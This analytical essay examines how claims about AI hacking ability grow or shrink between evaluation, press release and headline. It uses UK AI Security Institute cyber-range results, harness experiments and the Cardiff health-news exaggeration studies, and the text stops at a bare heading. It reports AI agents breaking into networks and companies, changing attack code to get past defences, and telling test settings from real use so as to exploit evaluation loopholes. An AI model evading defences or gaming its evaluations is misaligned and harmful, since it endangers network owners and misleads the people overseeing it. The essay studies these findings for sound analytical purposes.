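# How exaggerated reports of AI hacking ability distort threat perception

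## What capability studies are, and what it means to exaggerate one

A capability study is a test, or the report of a test, of what an AI system can do under stated conditions. In computer security, these studies usually test offensive ability, meaning whether the system can find weaknesses in other people's computers, use them to break in, and combine several into an attack. Government institutes, AI companies and security firms all run such studies. Many of the people who act on the results never read the study. They rely on an announcement, a news story, a consultant's report or an official briefing, and the claim can grow or shrink each time someone rewrites it. Organisations then spend money and governments write rules based on whichever version reached them.

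### Some vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw. A flaw can be far from a working exploit, because many flaws are hard to reach, and an attacker who wants a whole network usually needs several exploits in a row. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, distinguishes between the two when it describes Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off much of the current argument in April 2026. Anthropic reports that the model can identify "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and can also turn them into working exploits. News stories often report only the number of flaws found, which is different from the number of break-ins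 made possible.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. Before ranges, testers relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, moved beyond these puzzles because they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute's ranges have a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and some defensive tools.

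The harness (some researchers call it a scaffold) is the code, tools and instructions around a model that allow it to act. A language model alone produces only text, and the harness runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the combination of model, harness, tools and autonomy as the unit of risk, because testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity work to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in a large threat, but the technical point is sound. A result therefore describes the whole setup, not just the model named in the headline.

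The last term, baseline, is most often left out. It means what an attacker could already do without the system under test. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC, which advises British organisations on security, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Without the agency's qualifications, the statement would read like a report of new capabilities.

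### What AI models can do as of December 2026

The threat from AI hacking is real. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest cyber range, or simulated network, it had built, without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges, including the one that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish in April, had a deliberately planted route for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

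The test conditions matter as much as the score, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains them plainly. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. No security team watched the network or responded. The test network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, although they still had no login credentials. However, the institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities.

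OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's own scale for dangerous abilities. A model reaches that tier if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal. The institute's results support the rating under the second criterion, but someone who hears only "Critical" might reasonably assume the first, which is much more alarming.

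Attackers also use these tools outside laboratories. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who, from 25 September, sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and left them to work. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, for roughly $5,000 in model usage, or about $50 per breach with failed attempts included. Only about one target in twelve was breached, but at that cost an attacker doesn't need a high success rate.

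The dispute, then, is over size, timing and conditions. On size, the Frontier Model Forum, in *The AI Security Landscape*, an industry body, accepts that AI agents can find new vulnerabilities by themselves but argues that recent models follow long-term trends and do not represent a sudden jump. Its example is a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within a year, which proved largely correct. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points the other way. The institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run well ahead of both trends. I would put more weight on the institute's figures here

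, because they come from attack tasks and the forum's example comes from ordinary programming.

Accurate claims can also go out of date within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without any comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the British NCSC reported a marked rise. Martin's observation was accurate in September but would be wrong if repeated in December. Access to capable models will also widen. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* puts recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

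### From the test to the decision

A result usually goes from a test to a paper or lab post, then to a press release, a headline, a briefing and a decision. Zero Energy went through most of these steps within three days.

1. The test. Evaluators choose the target, the harness and the time limit, and they decide what counts as success. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra through the range between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).
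2. The paper or lab post. Usually the same people write it, and most of the conditions are still there. The institute published a blog post and a technical report.
3. The press release or announcement. Communications staff or executives pick out what outsiders should notice. Here the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the new tests. A more formal case is the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which promoted an earlier report as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation".
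4. The headline. Reporters and editors compress the story. Constantin's headline joins de Zoete's phrase to "in five hours", which was the time of the single fastest run.
5. The briefing. Agencies and vendors interpret the result for people who have to act. The British NCSC, which had a hand in the range's design, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the institute's post, so this step does not always wait for the press.
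6. The decision. Somebody patches, buys, regulates or does nothing.

The chain ends with two audiences. One is security practitioners, who run and defend computer systems. They decide what to fix first, what to disconnect and what to monitor, so they need to know which systems are exposed and to whom. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), from a small technology news site, reports that after Zero Energy the NCSC asked them to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, take old systems offline, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

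Policymakers (ministers, legislators, regulators) decide whether to require tests before release, restrict a model or warn an entire industry. They care more about how fast AI hacking ability is growing and who will have it next year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes policymakers' position as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Policymakers and security professionals can react very differently to the same announcement. After Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), officials in several countries met with banks and the White House weighed new release rules, while security professionals reacted more calmly.

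### Exaggeration, error, fraud and framing

An exaggeration is a claim that goes beyond what its source supports, whether it makes the threat look larger (inflation) or smaller (deflation). Because the claim is judged against its source rather than against the world, an exaggerated claim can turn out to be true. If a vendor had announced a surge of AI attacks in August based on a laboratory test, the vendor would have exaggerated even though a rise followed, because the test contained no data about attacks.

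Suppose a university team gives a model written descriptions of 40 known flaws in web software and an hour to work on each. The model produces working exploits for 14. The headline "AI can break into a third of websites" exaggerates this result, because the team counted flaws, not websites. A security firm's blog post titled "AI can only hack what you explain to it first" understates it, because the team never tested the model without the descriptions and so didn't show that it needs them.

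Exaggeration is much harder to police than error or fraud because it needs neither false data nor bad intent. An error is a mistake about a fact, such as a reporter writing 12 runs as 120. It may enlarge a claim, but a correction settles the matter. Fraud means inventing or altering results on purpose. Comparing a headline with the study will not expose fraud, because the two may match perfectly.

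Framing is the choice of what to stress, leave out or compare, and it can mislead even when every statement is true. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both reports are correct, but only the median describes a typical successful run. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, points out that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version that the test's makers rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Readers who saw only the 100% might think the model can exploit anything, and those who saw only the 39% wouldn't know that it had exhausted the older test. Selective framing becomes exaggeration when it would lead an ordinary reader to believe something the source does not support, though people will disagree about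 when that happens.

Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) is an easier case to judge. Its title means roughly "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts had spent months building it." The model tested had its safeguards off, unlike the public product, the "British security" was a simulated company, and five hours was the time for the best run. The page's summary line does say that the results come from a test environment. Comparing hours with months is also meaningless, as Thesis9 notes of similar coverage, because it sets the time to build a test against the time to pass it. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) has a title about as short, but it includes the most important word, "test".

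A single headline can also exaggerate a threat in one way and understate it in another. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform attack and defence within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) sounds more urgent than the warning, but it also implies that such attacks had not begun. The previous autumn, Anthropic had reported a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI.

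People who understate a study's findings tend to cite its own caveats. They can fairly say that Zero Energy had no defenders watching and that the models started with too much access. The NCSC warned, in a passage that KBY Technologies quotes, against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But the agency also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. A commentator who cites the missing defenders as evidence that real companies are safe goes as far beyond the source as the Polish headline did.

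## What a hacking test on an AI model measures

A hacking test on an AI model measures how often one setup reaches one goal under conditions the evaluators chose. The setup is the model, its harness and a budget, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The goal might be to obtain a secret file from a server, crash a program or take control of a whole network. Scores can change a lot when evaluators change the setup, goal or conditions, even if the model stays the same. A score like 73% therefore means very little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

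### The main designs

Capture-the-flag challenges are the simplest kind of hacking test. Evaluators hide a string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small system, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. Scoring is objective because a model can't pass by merely claiming success. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. In April 2026, it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025.

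These puzzles leave out most of the work of a real intrusion. The model knows that a weakness exists, needs only a few skills at a time, and rarely has to use what it gained on one machine to attack the next. The puzzles can also become too easy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set, so CyBench can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

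Exploit benchmarks only test whether a model can exploit flaws that people have already found. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, a blog post by MindFort, a company that sells automated security testing, describes ExploitBench as a set of 20 severe flaws across 13 released versions of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, which is good evidence that the model can write difficult exploits but weak evidence that it can find new flaws. The model may also have read about old flaws during training. Its drop to 39% on a rebuilt version of the benchmark with newer flaws fits that explanation, although the newer flaws may simply be harder.

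Cyber ranges test the long chain of steps that puzzles leave out. The model has to explore the network, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach another, and recover when something fails. Evaluators can count the steps it completes, which gives more information than pass or fail. But most ranges have a route that a designer planted, so they measure whether a model can find a path already known to exist. Each range is also a single network, so repeated runs on it don't show how well the model would do against other companies' networks.

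Tests on real software have no planted route to a solution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, describes one called FrontierCyber, in which the model gets a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Irregular, which did this work with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days during the test, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server.

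GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular responsibly withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be exploitable, so outsiders have to take more on trust than they would with a public puzzle.

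The difficulty labels on such tests should also be read with caution. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard. It did better on Hard than on Medium because the labels are people's predictions of difficulty, and models evidently find different things hard than those people do. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Nobody knows how well the Elite label matches what models find hard, so this result shouldn't be read as a stable ceiling.

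Planted flaws can be much easier for AI models than real ones. Booz Allen tested both when it ranked 18 models for its Cyber Weapon Index, giving them compiled programs without the source code. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that nearly every model did well on a planted flaw, while nine leading models all scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large production library. Booz Allen's account is muddled, because the same paragraph credits Anthropic's best models with spotting the real flaw and Mythos with understanding it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros reflect the scoring and don't describe every attempt, which seems right. Even so, the gap between the results on the planted flaw and the real one is large.

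One problem is that few people define what they want to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested or didn't define it at all, and slightly under half came with no evidence that they measured it. Hacking tests are better than most because it is possible to verify that a model retrieved a flag or caused a crash. The weakest step is inferring from a retrieved flag that the model can hack companies.

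### AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview combined two of these designs, and it has probably shaped opinion about AI hacking as much as any other test. The model succeeded on expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

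The network in The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. In a company with a working security team, a noisy scan of the network might lead somebody to disconnect the machine it came from, ending the attack at step five. A human attacker who moves slowly to avoid notice would look worse on this range than one who tries everything at once.

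AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. Many real organisations are small and weakly defended. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. People quote whichever half of this conclusion suits their argument, but the test supports both.

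Failed tests should be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

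*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a second AISI evaluation, published on 30 April, in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. GPT-5.5 leads in that evaluation, but comparing its score with Mythos Preview's 73% from the first evaluation would put Mythos Preview ahead. Gaps of two or three points between models are too small to support a ranking.

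### What three successes in ten allow one to claim

Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is the share of runs it would succeed in if AISI could repeat the test thousands of times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express the uncertainty. It is a range built by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

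The standard exact method for small samples shows that three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would win three or more runs out of ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65% rate would win three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. Another common method, the Wilson interval, gives about 11% to 60%, which is hardly more precise.

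The table applies the exact method to the AI Security Institute's range results, including those for the later Mythos Preview version and the two models that solved Zero Energy.

| Model and range | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
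| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The best-supported claim is that Mythos Preview can complete the range. One success would have been enough to show this, however uncertain the success rate is. The test doesn't show that "Mythos Preview takes over corporate networks 30% of the time", because the rate is uncertain and there was only one network. It also doesn't show that "Mythos Preview usually fails", because the interval for the true success rate includes values above one half.

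Comparisons between models are less reliable than they look. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, a gap of 3 to 0 successes in ten runs each would still occur by chance about one time in five. The average number of steps, 22 against 16, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, because every run contributes to it. The apparent doubling from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not completed, makes a real improvement much more likely.

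A low success rate can also be more dangerous than it seems, because attackers can try again. A model with a 30% chance per run has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about half. This calculation best fits an attacker who doesn't care which company gets breached. If a single company has people watching its network, each failed run could alert them and make the next one harder. The Last Ones had no one monitoring the network.

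Estimating a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 runs. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, which helps explain why evaluators stop at ten. A confidence interval covers only random variation between runs. More runs wouldn't reduce the larger uncertainty about how well one simulated network represents real ones.

### Results on defended networks

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. In July 2026, it still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Other evaluators have added some of these features, and AISI has since done so too.

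A system may be called "defended" because it has software that logs or blocks suspicious activity, because it is carefully configured to leave few weaknesses, or because staff respond to alarms. A test can include one of these defenses and omit the others, and this difference rarely appears in headlines.

Booz Allen tested models on a production-grade company network and scored them using the network's logs and intrusion sensors. This is more reliable than using the models' own reports, which sometimes include successes that didn't happen. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password, and it was the only one of the 18 models to break in without one. Because sensors record attacks but don't stop them as human defenders might, the result is stronger evidence that a model can complete an intrusion in a realistic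 network than that it can do so against active defenders.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on individual machines. The lab found that leading AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks and sometimes changed their attack code to get past those defences. So defensive software will not reliably stop a capable agent, though it may well slow one down.

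GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost everything Irregular measured, and its average success on long, multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. The exception was a group of tasks called Evasion, where the two models scored 52% and 51%. If that pattern holds, the newer model improved least at evasion, a skill that undefended ranges don't test. The evidence is thin, because Evasion was only one of three groups in a set of 22 challenges.

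Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models solved, belongs somewhere in the middle. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and gave it automated security controls, as Constantin and Thesis9 report, but nobody was on duty to respond. The configuration mistake that gave the models extra internal access also changed what the test measured. According to Thesis9, AISI considers the models to have started from assumed compromise, as if an intruder were already inside. The next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately, which should show how much of the achievement was breaking in and how much was moving around afterwards.

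The word "hardened" is particularly confusing here. The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers that GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which involves attacks on hardened targets. Irregular found that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These statements are compatible if Irregular's "fully hardened" systems are harder to breach than AISI's simulated company, which is likely, but Irregular's post doesn't define the term. Readers who see only one statement will get a very different idea of how safe a well-run network is from readers who see only the other.

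Success rates also can't show which model is better once every model gets a perfect score. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last, but the Astra models got perfect scores on its first use. Evaluators have to compare their time and cost instead. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which was nearly three times as long and about two and a half times as expensive as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

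### Model or harness

A hacking test score depends on the rest of the setup as well as the model. Riegler and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the model's contribution in one small case.

The test used a program of about 550 lines of C code with nine planted flaws, each of a different type. The program also contained safe code that looked dangerous, to catch out tools that only search for suspicious words. A very small language model had to find the flaws. It has 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and runs on an ordinary laptop.

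In the full version, the model worked inside a pipeline with several handmade parts. Pattern-matching rules searched the code for risky constructions. The pipeline ran the program on test inputs the researchers had written by hand, and on variations of them, while a standard tool called AddressSanitizer checked for memory errors. A final layer cleaned up the labels. This version found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

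The researchers then switched off the pattern rules, the handcrafted inputs and the tidying layer. Working alone, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and got the type of flaw right for only one. None of the inputs it invented triggered any of the nine flaws, whereas the full setup had produced confirmed crashes for all nine.

The researchers traced each of the nine discoveries to its source and found that the pattern rules and handcrafted inputs accounted for seven. The pipeline attributed one to the model, but another component had already found that flaw. The full setup did find every flaw, but a headline such as "tiny AI model finds every security flaw" would have badly overstated the model's contribution.

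Riegler and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the nine-out-of-nine result. They had revised the pipeline through five versions while testing it on these same nine flaws, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. One early version also reported a perfect score because a bug let it read the answers from comments in the code. The useful finding is the gap between the two conditions, since tuning the pipeline did not improve the model's performance without it. The experiment did not vary model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would need the pipeline. In a separate experiment, an automated judge counted 40% of attempts to get harmful content from one model as successes, but a human check found no usable harmful content in any of them.

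Harnesses matter for leading models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used. AgentFlow also used an automated search to improve a harness around an openly available model. With the improved harness, the model found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search took a week on 192 specialised processors.

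Booz Allen gave the 18 models in its ranking no supporting software, to measure what each could do alone. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. When Booz Allen added an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks and has since revised some of the rankings, so the exact gap deserves some scepticism, but the direction of the effect agrees with AgentFlow's results.

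Riegler's experiment is a reason not to credit a model with work that its harness did, and Booz Allen's is a reason not to assume a model is harmless because it scored badly without a harness. Attempts to match Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap models also need to separate the model's contribution from the harness's before anyone can say what they prove.

### How a test can understate ability

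Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through the instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing budget they give it. Weak elicitation gives a capable model a low score. Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's own evaluation is therefore a lower bound on what its model can do. Someone else with a better harness or more money may get better results from it.

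The effect of the token budget on a test result is the easiest to see. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100 million token limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A report that the model "managed only 22 of 32 steps" would therefore partly reflect the limit AISI set.

The AI Security Institute's estimates of how long a task models can complete show the same effect, by design. These estimates, called time horizons, measure a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. It says this understates what the newest models can do.

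The institute now needs the cap because, without it, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute removed the cap. The estimates for these models could be off in either direction, because six tasks are very few and human experts have timed themselves on only some of them. And since the best models almost never fail, their results mostly reflect how long the test's tasks are, rather than the limit of the models' ability.

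A test result can become outdated because developers often keep training a model after evaluators test it. One version of Mythos Preview failed the industrial range Cooling Tower, and a newer version with the same name beat it. Someone who remembered only the failure would have been out of date, even though no new model had appeared in the news.

Models may also behave differently in a test than in use. Bengio and colleagues warned in early 2026 that models had become more likely to tell test settings from real ones and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that holds back because it recognises a test will score too low, while one that finds a shortcut to the flag will score too high. An evaluator can't detect either problem from the final score alone, which is a good reason to read the logs.

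Failing a test is weaker evidence of a model's ability than passing it. A model that passes has shown that it can do the task under those conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task in those attempts, with that setup and budget. According to Thesis9, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

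## From research paper to press release to headline

Researchers have studied how claims change between paper and headline most closely in health news, because one finding often results in a journal paper, a university press release and several news stories. Anyone can compare these to see where a claim became stronger.

### The Cardiff study

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, investigated whether exaggeration in health stories came from journalists or universities. They collected and coded 462 press releases about published health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the paper behind each release and the 668 news stories that followed. A second person independently coded about a quarter of the releases and papers and a fifth of the stories, and the coders agreed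 91% of the time.

They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- Advice that told readers to change their behaviour more directly than the paper did.
- Causal claims that went beyond a correlation. If wine drinkers get more of some disease, the wine may be causing it, but illness may also lead people to drink, or something else may explain both.
- Human claims that presented a result from animals, cells or simulations as a result about people.

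For causal claims, the coders placed each statement on a seven-point scale, from weakest to strongest:

1. No statement about a relationship.
2. A statement that there is no relationship.
3. Correlational: "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates".
4. Ambiguous: "drinking wine linked to cancer risk".
5. Conditional: "drinking wine might increase cancer risk".
6. Can cause: "drinking wine can increase cancer risk".
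7. Unconditional: "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

They coded the title and first two sentences of each release and story, because news writers put their main claim there. In papers, they coded the abstract and discussion. A release or story counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher on the scale than the paper's. The method measures exaggeration added after the paper, not whether the claim was true. A story that accurately repeated an exaggerated paper did not count as exaggerated, which is why the team thought its figures were too low.

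| Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press release. Scientists usually approve these releases, so Sumner and colleagues held the scientists mostly responsible and attributed their behavior to competition between universities.

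The paper also gives these links as odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds of exaggeration rose roughly twentyfold, from about 0.2 to about 4.3, but the share of stories that exaggerated rose only four and a half times, from 18% to 81%. Saying that stories were "20 times more likely" to exaggerate would therefore overstate the increase.

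### How much accurate press releases could change

The causal-claims figures allow a rough estimate of what accurate releases would achieve. Of the 261 stories about correlational studies, 92 followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed an accurate one. The overall share of stories that exaggerated was therefore

(92 × 0.81 + 169 × 0.18) / 261 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%, close to the 39% that the team estimated directly. If every release had matched its paper, and every story had then behaved like the 169, the share would have been 18%.

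That drop of 22 percentage points is an upper bound on what removing the exaggeration would do, because the study was observational. Nobody assigned the wording of the releases at random, so the papers behind the exaggerated ones may have differed from the rest. Imagine a paper on chocolate and heart disease that hints at a cause without quite claiming one. It tempts the press officer, and it would tempt a reporter who had never seen the release. Correcting the release wouldn't remove the reporter's temptation, so some of those stories would exaggerate anyway and the true figure would land somewhere between 18% and 40%. (A release that openly warned against the causal reading might do better than one that merely avoided it, but the calculation doesn't cover that.)

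A later randomised trial also supports this. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) found that assigning more careful wording to press releases raised the share of news headlines that matched the evidence only from 52% to 56%. However, many releases in the comparison group were already careful, which weakened the test.

Press releases have also improved in one documented case. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared the first half of 2014 with the first half of 2015, just after the Cardiff study came out. The share of releases that overstated a correlation fell from 28% to 13%. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. The team calculated that even if releases fully caused the pattern in the news, halving the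 exaggeration in releases would only have cut it in stories from about 30% to 22%, because many stories overstate a finding even when the release is accurate. The improvement in releases may be partly luck, since the comparable rate for 2011 was 19% and 2014 may have been a bad year.

### Replications

The link for causal claims has held up well. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeated the method on 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. Journals exaggerated less often than universities had. In the Netherlands, a separate team's *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018) examined 129 university releases from 2015 and 185 news stories. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press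 releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original 20 British universities with releases from 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every document.

| Study | Releases that exaggerated causal claims | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
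| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Schat and colleagues, 2018 | 20% | 92% | 6% |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

The Dutch figures combine causal claims with other conclusions and rest on only 40 exaggerated stories, so the 92% is less certain than it looks. Leiden University's *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018) gives an example of the kind of exaggeration the Dutch team studied. Researchers found that men who still had a creative job later in life were less likely to develop Parkinson's disease, and the media then claimed that creative work can protect against it.

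Among stories based on journal releases, 46% exaggerated advice when the release did and 25% when it didn't, a much smaller gap than for causal claims. In the 2019 replication the link disappeared: 49% of stories exaggerated advice after an exaggerated release and 60% after an accurate one. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggeration is the reason. If a study finds that people who eat chocolate have less of some disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much. The coders had to mark that warning as exaggeration because it isn't in the paper.

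Health writers also add exaggeration. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) examined medical news on the website of the German physicians' journal. Of 100 headlines with a matching press release, 78 stated a cause without hedging, and 46 of those made a stronger claim than anything in the release. This is evidence against always blaming the press office, though I expect the share of blame to vary with who writes the headline and how.

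Fine distinctions in wording may also matter less to readers than to the researchers who code the texts. Later Cardiff work found that readers don't consistently rank "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase" in order of strength, though they see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. Merging the weaker categories lowers the measured rate of exaggeration, but the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news remains.

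### Whether exaggeration wins more coverage

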